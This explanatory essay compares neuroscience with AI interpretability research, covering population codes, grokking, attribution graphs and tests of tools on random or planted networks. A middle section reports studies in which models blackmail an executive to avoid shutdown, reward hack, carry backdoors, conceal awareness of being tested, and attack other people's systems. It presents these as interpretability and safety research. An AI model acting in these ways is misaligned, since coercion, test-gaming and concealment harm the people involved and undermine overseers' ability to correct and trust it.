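Neuroscientists have long argued about whether single brain cells stand for single things. One extreme is the "grandmother cell", which would fire for one person and nobody else. The other is a *population code*, in which the combined activity of many cells carries the information. Most findings fall somewhere in between. Even the hippocampal unit that responded to Jennifer Aniston probably had dozens of other triggers, and when researchers tested it again the next day, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who acted with her in *Friends*. Such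 related triggers look more like Cammarata's spreading branches than an arbitrary mixture.

Researchers can decode a monkey's arm movements by adding up the preferred directions of cells in its motor cortex. These cells form a population code, though each is easy to label. A cell that prefers upward movement fires about equally for movements 60 degrees to the left and right of that direction, so its firing rate alone can't distinguish them. Artificial neurons could also have accurate individual labels while much of the information is in their combined activity.

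Other brain cells can't be labelled by a single feature. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. Many cells responded to particular combinations of picture, position in the sequence and type of memory test. Neuroscientists call this *mixed selectivity*, which is close to what AI researchers call polysemanticity. When the monkeys made mistakes, the population's responses were less varied, which suggests that the mixing helped them do the task. On this view, a mixed cell can give later cells more combinations to learn from, so it isn't necessarily a sign of overcrowding.

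Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, worked out mathematically when a network trained to classify things should develop neurons that each represent one factor behind its data, and when it should develop neurons that mix several. Suppose the network has exactly as many neurons as there are independent factors, activity cannot be negative, and activity uses energy. Under some further assumptions about the data, the best solution gives each factor its own neuron. Real neurons meet two of these conditions, since they cannot fire a negative number of spikes and each spike uses energy. If the categories instead depend only on a compressed summary of the factors, the network learns a distributed code, which a method like a sparse autoencoder can unmix if few factors are present at a time. These proofs are about simplified networks, and nobody knows how many independent factors a brain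 or a language model has to represent. The proofs still suggest that both kinds of neuron could be normal, and that the same system might have both.

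## How much of a large model's behaviour has been explained?

Even with an accurate description of every neuron, researchers would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce an answer. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) notes that most research covers only fragments of that task. Jacob Hilton put the share that researchers understand at less than 0.01%, and nobody claims to have explained a large model completely. Researchers have come much closer with some very small networks, one of which shows what a full explanation looks like.

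### A network that adds by rotating

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues published an explanation of a one-layer transformer with a little over 200,000 weights, which they had trained only to add modulo 113. In this kind of addition, numbers start again from 0 after 112, like hours on a clock, so 60 + 80 gives 140 − 113 = 27.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. Thousands of training steps later, it began to get nearly all the unseen sums right, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*. By then it had to be using some general method, and the team found that method in its weights.

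The network represents each number as an angle. In the simplest version, each step of 1 is a rotation of 360°/113, or about 3.19°. The number 60 is then at 191.15° and 80 is at 254.87°. They add up to 446.02°, which is one full turn plus 86.02°, the angle for 27. Because a full turn returns to the angle for 0, adding angles restarts the count at 113.

The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle rather than the angle itself, and combines them in a way that follows a rule from school trigonometry:

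cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

It then gives every possible answer c a score, which is highest when the angle for c matches the angle for the sum:

score(c) = cos(360° × k × (a + b − c) / 113), added up over several values of k

The value of k sets how fast the angle turns. With k = 1, the wrong answer 28 would score 0.998 against 1 for the right answer, which is too close to be reliable. A higher k separates neighbouring numbers but brings some distant ones close together. The network deals with this by using five values of k at once, because a wrong answer that does well on one of them usually does badly on another. If all five counted equally, the scores for 60 + 80 would include these:

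| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 28 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

To test the explanation, the researchers removed individual values of k from the network's computation. Removing any of these five made the network's answers much worse, while removing the others did no harm. The network also has only 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone can test it on all of them. This is impossible with a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different prompts of just ten tokens.

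Even here, the explanation applies only to the network studied, not to every network that does the same task. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design could lead it to learn a different procedure for the same sums.

### Tracing one answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, can do too many things for anyone to analyse it this way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead tried to explain one answer at a time. For example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised that "Austin" tends to follow text like this.

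The researchers first built a substitute for the model that was easier to read. They trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, which imitates all the model's MLP layers together, and gave it 30 million features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones.

The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. These corrections, called *error nodes*, make the substitute's output match the model's, but nobody can interpret them. The researchers also copy the attention patterns from the real model's run and keep them fixed. With those fixed, working out how one feature affects another takes only simple arithmetic:

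contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of these contributions, leading from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. The researchers remove the weaker contributions and group features with similar meanings by hand. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and then "Texas" and "capital" lead to "say Austin".

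The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the real model's activations. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

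This is good evidence that the model uses "Texas" as an intermediate step. The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

However, some of the tests are weaker than they look. The researchers hold features at chosen values up to a certain layer, so the direct effects they measure before that layer are guaranteed to agree with the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer, which could disagree with the graph.

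### Rhymes and sums

Sometimes the method reveals a process that the researchers didn't expect. They asked the model to write a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word, because a language model produces one token at a time.

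Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to write a different line ending in "habit". When the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, steering the model towards "green" worked only at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

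Claude 3.5 Haiku can also add, but it doesn't use the method of Nanda's small network. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates that the total is near 92. Another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, however, it described the usual schoolbook method.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token was the year of publication. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. An explanation based on simple sums thus correctly predicted the model's behaviour in a very different kind of text, which most explanations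 of single answers can't do.

### The other three-quarters

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose those prompts themselves, and the cases they published are the successes. They also say that even the successful cases reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the figure doesn't mean they can explain a quarter of what the model does.

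One reason for the failures is that the graphs treat attention patterns as given, so they cannot explain why the model used information from one word and not another. The researchers met this problem when the model had to give the opposite of "small" in French. The crucial step from the idea of an opposite to the idea of "large" seemed to work by changing where the model's attention went, so the graphs did not show it.

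The method is also slow for anything longer than a phrase, because each graph explains only one token. A trained researcher usually needs an hour or two to understand a graph broadly, and longer to test that understanding. At one hour per token, a 1,000-token answer would take 25 40-hour weeks, even if every graph were informative. Researchers wouldn't need to trace every token to explain the main point of an answer, but they would have to know in advance which tokens mattered.

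### Desperation and blackmail

Researchers can also explain behaviour more coarsely, by looking for an internal state that affects many of a model's decisions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, and found patterns of activation for concepts such as happiness, anger and calm. *Emotion Concepts in LLMs*, a summary of the study, gives the number of emotion concepts as 171.

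In the most worrying result, the researchers turned up the pattern for desperation, and the model became more likely to attempt blackmail in a test. It also became more likely to *reward hack*, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked, such as by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that models have such patterns because training pushes them to act like a character with human-like traits, and it may be natural for them to develop machinery that imitates parts of human psychology.

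A smaller study, *Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State*, found a similar effect in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. In its scenario, the model faces shutdown and can save itself by blackmailing an executive. Given the same prompt each time, the model resorted to blackmail in about two-thirds of runs. The study found a direction along which the model's activations differed between runs that led to blackmail and runs that didn't. Standard methods of steering along this direction had little success, but steering between "desperate" and "calm" could make blackmail more or less common.

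The signal that best revealed the decision was therefore a poor way to change it. Someone who had only trained a probe might have assumed they had found the cause. The desperation results come closer to a causal explanation, since they predict which way the model's behaviour will move. They don't explain how the model composes a threat, or why it makes one in one run and not the next.

*How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a commentary from Stanford's Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory, compares this kind of work to psychiatry. The comparison seems apt, because a psychiatrist may know that a drug relieves anxiety without knowing which circuits it acts on. The commentary calls it debatable whether a model's emotional computations can teach us about those in the brain. But it says there is a useful lesson in trying to analyse a system whose components can all be inspected while the principles by which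 they work together remain unclear.

### Do these methods help with safety?

An explanation can be incomplete and still help developers catch problems. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether individual neurons are useful in this way. Unlike probes and sparse autoencoders, a model's neurons need no separate training. Shone and Dunlap had an AI agent or a simple search program choose relevant neurons, using descriptions of the neurons, the passages that activated them most, and the words their outputs made more likely.

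These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who has good examples should therefore probably train a classifier. Shone and Dunlap also used the neurons' outputs to steer models, which worked about as well as trained steering methods.

Neurons may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Shone and Dunlap compared models before and after fine-tuning that gave them hidden behaviours. Some had a *backdoor*, which makes a model behave differently when a secret trigger appears in its prompt. Others had picked up a trait from text written by another model, even though the text never mentioned the trait. Comparing the neurons helped an auditor find what had changed. Fine-tuning had often reused functions the neurons already performed, so descriptions of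 the original model's neurons can still be informative afterwards.

They also examined *unlearning*, training meant to make a model forget dangerous information, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, using a mechanism similar to a backdoor. A developer who only asked the model questions might see the same fall in accuracy either way, so examining the model's internals gives information that ordinary testing could miss.

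Another approach is to have a model translate its own activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation vector in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. If the rebuilt vector is accurate, the description must have preserved much of the information in the original.

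Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. However, training directly rewards only accurate reconstruction, not truthful or even readable descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods, including changes to the prompts.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

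In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the largest in the field, had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team would instead work on practical problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and where interpretability researchers have an advantage, and would measure its progress with experiments. The change is notable because Nanda had led the work on the modular-addition network.

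The DeepMind team says that most techniques struggle with models that reason at length or work as agents. The Dallas graph explains one token from one run of the model, but an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens, call other programs and read the results. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. The model also picks tokens partly at random, so a small early difference can lead to a completely different sequence of actions. Explaining any single step may not reveal why the agent reached its final result.

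Anthropic's team has since made a similar change, and Lindsey gives two reasons. First, developers have until now learned a good deal by reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Second, Anthropic needs to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on other people's systems, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

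The older ambition hasn't disappeared. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count both "ambitious" and "pragmatic" interpretability among six current approaches. But they warn that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

### Does an explanation hold for new inputs?

Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs because they show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They suspect but cannot guarantee that it operates in others. This evidence is not enough for a developer who wants to know whether a model will behave safely next month.

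testingthewaters proposes a simple standard for judging an explanation, which is whether it predicts a model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. The Dallas graph adds little by this standard if the question is what the model will answer, because anyone who knows American geography could guess "Austin". It does better on a question about what will happen if someone swaps Texas for California inside the model. The study of *Polymer* citations does better still, because few people would guess that changing an arithmetic feature would change a journal's date.

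testingthewaters would also like to see explanations tested on the rare strings of text that make some models behave erratically. Developers most need a warning in unusual situations like these. Lindsey and colleagues accept that their own method would be very likely to miss a computation that mattered for safety. If they looked for a dangerous mechanism and found none, they would become only slightly more confident that the model was safe.

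### Explanations that people can't follow

A complete explanation of a large model might also be too long or too strange for people to follow. Lindsey and colleagues most consistently found that the model's computations were very complex, even for simple prompts. Their published diagrams are heavily simplified, and they say that a faithful description would need an overwhelmingly large graph. Lillicrap and Kording had already argued that a network that plays Go may have no short description.

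Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports a warning from the physicist Mario Krenn that the same problem could arise outside AI research, because computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", but suggests that new tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could divide such solutions into manageable pieces.

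Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tried to teach people what a network has learned. She worked with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess far better than any human. Chess grandmasters studied some of the ideas behind its moves by solving puzzles, without verbal explanation. They improved at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas, although it was hard to judge how completely.

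The grandmasters' progress suggests that people can learn some ideas that no human already knows. But the grandmasters were already experts, and a program can check the answer to a chess puzzle. There is no obvious equivalent check for most scientific questions, or for the question of why a language model gave a particular piece of advice. A scientist who could use an unfamiliar idea but not explain it would also have trouble convincing colleagues.

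### Automated research and a theory of learning

AI may be able to do much of the work of interpretation. Cammarata hopes that AI agents can run experiments on neurons and circuits in enormous numbers, which he thinks will be easier if neurons are as readable as he believes. Tigges and colleagues have already had agents write and test descriptions of neurons. At ten minutes per neuron, 10,000 agents working in parallel could study all of Qwen2.5-32B's neurons in

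1,769,472 × 10 minutes ÷ 10,000 ≈ 1,770 minutes

or about 30 hours, compared with nearly 150 years for one person. The number of parts may therefore stop being the main obstacle fairly soon.

Agents still need a well-defined question, and it isn't clear what they should look for once they move from neurons to circuits. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that researchers lack a good account of what a circuit is, including how to tell where one ends and another begins. These seemingly minor details of definition may be the real source of confusion. Without an agreed definition, two agents could divide the same network into different circuits and both have evidence for their answers. Barez and colleagues also list false confidence from a partial or wrong explanation among the risks of interpretability, and many fluent, automatically written explanations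 could make this risk worse.

A theory of how networks learn would instead explain regularities that hold across many models. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is already emerging. They point out that nothing about training is hidden, so they see the central obstacle as complexity rather than opacity. They compare interpretability to biology and this kind of theory to physics.

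Scaling laws are an example of what they have in mind. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted an equation that predicts a language model's loss from its number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

loss ≈ E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

E, A and B are constants. Doubling the number of weights shrinks the second term by about 21%, whatever the model's size. A developer can use an equation like this to predict how well a model will perform before spending millions of dollars to train it.

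That is a prediction about a new case, and neuroscience has few comparable ones. But the equation predicts an average over all kinds of text. It can't predict whether the model will plan its rhymes or blackmail an executive. Simon and colleagues don't expect their theory to describe everything, and compare a complete description to a map as large as the world. They hope the theory will give interpretability a firmer foundation. Even a successful theory of learning would therefore leave much of a particular model's behaviour for other methods to explain.

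### How do the best-understood animal circuits compare?

Neuroscientists have explained a few small circuits thoroughly. One of them, the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, has about 30 neurons and produces the rhythms that move the animal's stomach. Researchers have identified its cells, mapped their connections and killed single cells to find out what each contributes. They can remove the ganglion and keep it alive in a dish, where it keeps producing a recognisable rhythm.

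Even this circuit has more than one possible explanation at the level of detail of a model's weights. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a simplified circuit, varying the properties of the cells and the strengths of the synapses. About 450,000 of them produced a rhythm within the range seen in real animals. So knowing what the circuit does and how its cells connect is not enough to work out those properties and strengths, whereas anyone with a copy of an artificial network can read its weights from the file.

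The fruit fly's sense of direction is another good example. A ring of cells in the centre of its brain contains a patch of activity that moves as the fly turns, like a compass needle. Theorists proposed such rings in the 1990s to explain how mammals keep track of direction, and researchers saw one at work in a fly in 2015. Others have since used light to move the patch, and the fly's wiring diagram contains the kinds of connection the theory requires. In 2022 Cheng Lyu, Larry Abbott and Gaby Maimon showed how the fly also works out which way it is travelling. It represents several directions as waves of activity across rows of cells and adds the waves together. Like the modular-addition network, the fly relies on sines and cosines, but it uses them to add vectors rather than numbers.

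In both animals, the explanation covers one function across most of the conditions in which the animal uses it. The best explanations of large language models are narrower. Researchers can name the intermediate step in the Dallas answer and change it at will, but they can't explain how the model answers geography questions in general. But they traced that answer in hours, while the animal circuits took decades. They have also partly explained how a model rhymes and adds, and nobody can trace either process from cell to cell in a human brain.

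Researchers in both fields have explained only a very small share of what their systems do. Of the examples here, only the modular-addition network has an explanation that researchers can check on every possible input. They can do so because they have full access to the network and it has only one task. The crab's stomach circuit also has a narrower range of behaviour than a language model, so researchers can observe most of what it does.

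## Do the tools give the right answer when it is already known?

Nobody can look up the correct explanation of a brain or a large language model, so researchers may use a method for years even if its explanations are plausible but wrong. They can test the method on something people already understand. The cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined such a test in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), using a broken transistor radio with about a hundred parts. His biologists buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher finds that the music stops without a long extendable rod, and names it the Most Important Component. Another shows that some radios play without the rod but need a graphite object, and names that the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which of the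 two parts a radio needs.

In Lazebnik's story, biologists can repair a radio with a burnt-out part because they can see the damage. They would probably fail if every part were intact but some were badly tuned, although a trained repairman could fix it. Lazebnik argues that this is because engineers share a precise language, the circuit diagram with a value for every component, while biologists draw arrows between proteins. But he made up the biologists' results, so the story illustrates his view without testing it.

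### Three games on a 1970s chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip's silicon under a microscope and worked out every connection among its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches). Their simulation of the chip was accurate enough to run old video games, and it gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

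Jonas and Kording treated *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as three behaviours of an animal and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the chip only started them up.

Computer engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers and storing the result in a small piece of memory called a register. Then it fetches the next instruction. The part that adds is made of simpler adders, which are made of logic gates, each with a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to this description.

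They began with lesions, forcing each transistor in turn to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and damaging any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that any program can use, so a neuroscientist who called some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" would be mistaken.

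Next they measured tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing depends on some property of the outside world. They counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, and compared each transistor's spikes with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors spiked much more at certain brightnesses, as a neuron in the visual cortex might. None of the five they present directly helps set the brightness, and the differences in spiking probably came from differences between stages of the game.

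The wiring diagram was only slightly more informative. An algorithm sorted the transistors in one region into types according to their connections. One type mostly stored information, and two others mostly reversed a signal, turning on into off. These are real regularities, but they don't reveal what the circuits compute, and the chip physically has only one type of transistor.

Jonas and Kording also tried to infer connections from activity. *Granger causality* tests whether a region's future activity can be predicted better from its own past and another region's past than from its own past alone. The method correctly detected that the circuits that decode instructions influence the chip's status signals. But in *Pitfall* it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, on the other registers. In *Donkey Kong* it incorrectly detected communication between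 two parts of the decoder that work independently.

Averaging the activity in each region of the chip, as a brain scan does, produced rhythms that looked strikingly like a brain's. These rhythms were by-products of the computation and revealed little about how information moved through the chip.

Finally, they used *dimension reduction*, which describes the activity of many units with a few shared patterns:

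activity of a transistor ≈ w₁h₁(t) + w₂h₂(t) + … + w₆h₆(t)

Each h is a pattern over time, shared by all 3,510 transistors, and each w is the amount of that pattern in one transistor. Two of the patterns closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. Both signals are important to the chip, but finding them doesn't explain how it carries out an instruction.

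### Why complete data were not enough

Jonas and Kording recorded everything that happened in the chip, so they could not blame noise or missing cells. One problem was their choice of games as the behaviour to study. Even starting a game takes many operations, most of them shared with other games, so a transistor's link to one game is weak evidence of what the transistor does. If the chip had instead repeated a single addition, lesions could have shown which parts were needed for adding. The researchers also lacked a hypothesis. They point out that anyone who knew the chip contained adders could have searched for them.

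*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) mostly blames this second problem, and argues that AI researchers repeat the mistake when they use probes and activation patching without a prior theory of which parts do what. This criticism seems fair for probes but too harsh for patching. The Eiffel Tower experiment changes one fact in a sentence and keeps the rest constant, which is close to the kind of experiment Jonas and Kording say they needed.

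In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster describes a better way to study the chip. A researcher could set the voltages on one transistor and watch its output, then do the same with a handful of transistors to discover the logic gates. The next step would be larger circuits, such as an adder. This would probably work, since each step needs only a few inputs and outputs. To do the same in a brain, researchers would have to know where one module ends and the next begins, and they don't know whether the brain has such a hierarchy.

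The study divided neuroscientists. In *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas told Science News that when he presented it at a workshop, some people said they had thought of the same idea years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Evolution shaped the brain over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. Brains have backup circuits and change as they learn. In a brain, Sejnowski said, "the software is the hardware", while a chip can run any program.

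Some of these differences should have made the chip easier to study. It had no backup circuits to hide the effects of a lesion, and it did exactly the same thing every time. Sejnowski's point about software is more serious, and *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist's blog post, develops it. Engineers keep the layers of a computer separate so that transistor designers needn't think about games. As a result, there is no reason for a transistor to correspond to anything on the screen. A brain or an artificial network learns by gradually adjusting its parts to improve what the whole system does, which ties the parts more closely to the outside world. The post suggests that this is why researchers find cells that respond to Jennifer Aniston and artificial neurons that respond to dogs.

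This is a good reason to expect tuning curves to be more informative in brains than in chips. But a brain cell can also be tuned to something it plays no role in processing, and the chip shows how convincing such a tuning curve can look.

### Testing neuroscience on artificial networks

Grace Lindsay proposes a fairer test in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. An artificial network learns, has many simple units working in parallel, and in some cases predicts the activity of real neurons. To be a useful test of a method, the network only has to satisfy the method's assumptions. It doesn't have to work like a brain, just as two species don't have to solve a task in the same way for researchers to use one method on both.

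Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. Lindsay regards this as an advantage, because people who already know the answer can unconsciously steer an analysis towards it. She would use the tool to form a hypothesis about the network and then run the experiment that would best test it. If the prediction fails, the tool has not explained how the network works. Neuroscientists often can't run the best experiment on an animal. They can also attribute a puzzling result to a chemical they didn't measure or a region they didn't record, an excuse that isn't available with an artificial network.

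Work of this kind has cast doubt on neuroscientists' long-held assumption that a cell with a strong, clear preference for certain inputs must be important to what its region does. Several studies of artificial networks found that such preferences mattered far less to performance than this assumption implies, and that strong preferences sometimes went with worse performance.

Lindsay's approach and Jonas and Kording's have complementary weaknesses. A wrong explanation can still make a correct prediction, but researchers are more likely to notice the error when they know the real mechanism. AI researchers have therefore also tested their tools in two situations where they know part of the answer. They use networks that have learned nothing, where any learned mechanism a tool finds must be false, and networks whose mechanism they built themselves.

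### Dead salmon

A well-known warning about fMRI comes from a dead salmon that Craig Bennett and colleagues scanned in 2009. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. When they analyzed the data without correcting for multiple tests, the salmon appeared to have brain activity.

Méloux and colleagues call a result a "dead salmon" when a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known not to contain one. To produce one, they replaced the weights of BERT, an early Google language model, with random numbers. They then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe on its activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than chance, although the randomized network had learned nothing about films or English.

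A probe can beat chance on a random network because the network scrambles the same word in much the same way each time. The activations for "wonderful" therefore still differ from those for "awful", and the probe can learn the difference by itself. Beating chance shows that the activations contain information about the review, but that information may already have been in the input words.

Méloux and colleagues propose comparing a trained network with many random copies of the same design:

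p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks tested)

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 1%. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 4.8%, just below the usual 5% threshold.

They tried this on three tasks. In the film-review task, now with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third task was to read a place's latitude and longitude from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Before the first layer, the word vectors that the model had learned in training already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Adding random layers on top of these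 vectors lowered the figure to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the last layers.

The model had therefore learned some geography, but the layers contributed much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. A failed test also doesn't prove that a model learned nothing from training, since a different probe might have found a difference in the film reviews.

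Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the right words were highlighted in a passage. In the largest model, descriptions of features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained original, though the trained version was more clearly ahead in the smallest models.

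In random networks, however, the features tended to respond to one particular word or word fragment, at every depth. In trained networks, the features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract ideas. A feature that is active only for the word "bridge" is easy to describe accurately, so a high score for the description is poor evidence that the model has computed anything. Heap and colleagues recommend also measuring how abstract the features are.

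### Planted answers

Tests on random networks can reveal false discoveries, but not whether a tool would find a real mechanism. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data to test whether sparse autoencoders would. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated vectors by adding up about 20 of them at a time. Activations should have this structure if the superposition hypothesis is right. The researchers trained four types of autoencoder on the vectors and set each to look for the correct number of features.

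When all features were equally common, one type of autoencoder, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, found three of the 3,200 features, yet its reconstructions still accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the data. Many sets of directions can add up to roughly the right vector, so a good reconstruction doesn't mean that the autoencoder has found the right set.

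In real models, some features are far more common than others. When the researchers imitated this, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7 to 9%. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation, but they found almost only the most common features, so they could miss a rare but dangerous one.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested nearly random autoencoders on real language models. These scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.73 on editing facts, against 0.72. The scores are so close that these tests would not show whether an autoencoder had learned the model's own features. Some discoveries made with autoencoders still have value. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, had a specific effect on what Claude said.

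To test methods for finding circuits, researchers need a whole network with a known mechanism. *Tracr* (2023) translates a short readable program into the weights of a transformer. The resulting network does exactly what the program specifies, but most of its weights are zero, which makes it unlike a trained network, so a method that succeeds on it might fail on a trained one.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made the test more realistic by training new networks to follow the same steps. They assigned each step of a program to a component of the network. During training, they repeatedly copied a component's activation from one input to another, made the same change in the program, and adjusted the network's weights until both gave the same output. They also copied the activations of unassigned components, and penalised the network if its answer changed. This produced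 86 transformers with known circuits and ordinary-looking weights.

The researchers compared five ways of finding circuits on 16 of these networks. One of the best was ACDC, which tests connections one by one with real interventions and discards those that make little difference. Attribution patching, a shortcut that estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient, did poorly. A more careful version, which combines gradients from several points between the two activations, did nearly as well as ACDC. There were already theoretical reasons to distrust the simple shortcut, and the tests on planted circuits confirmed them.

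Some interpretability tools find the right answer, at least in small networks. But each network in the collection does only one task and has too few features to show superposition, so a method that works on these networks may fail on a large language model.

### Several explanations that all fit

Unlike a planted circuit, which has one right answer because somebody chose it, a network that learned by itself may have several explanations that pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such explanations in a network they had trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough to check exhaustively.

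There are different ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true but not both. Another is to check whether only the first is true or only the second is. The researchers tested two procedures and found that each matched the network perfectly in several places. When they instead started by looking for circuits, they found many that reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and more than one valid interpretation of the same circuit.

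The earlier paper on dead salmon has a simpler example. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A common test of a circuit is to switch off everything outside it and see whether the output stays the same. A passes this test alone, and so does B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because they are the same size. But forcing one of the units to 1 when the input is 0 distinguishes between the explanations:

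| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Only A matters" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
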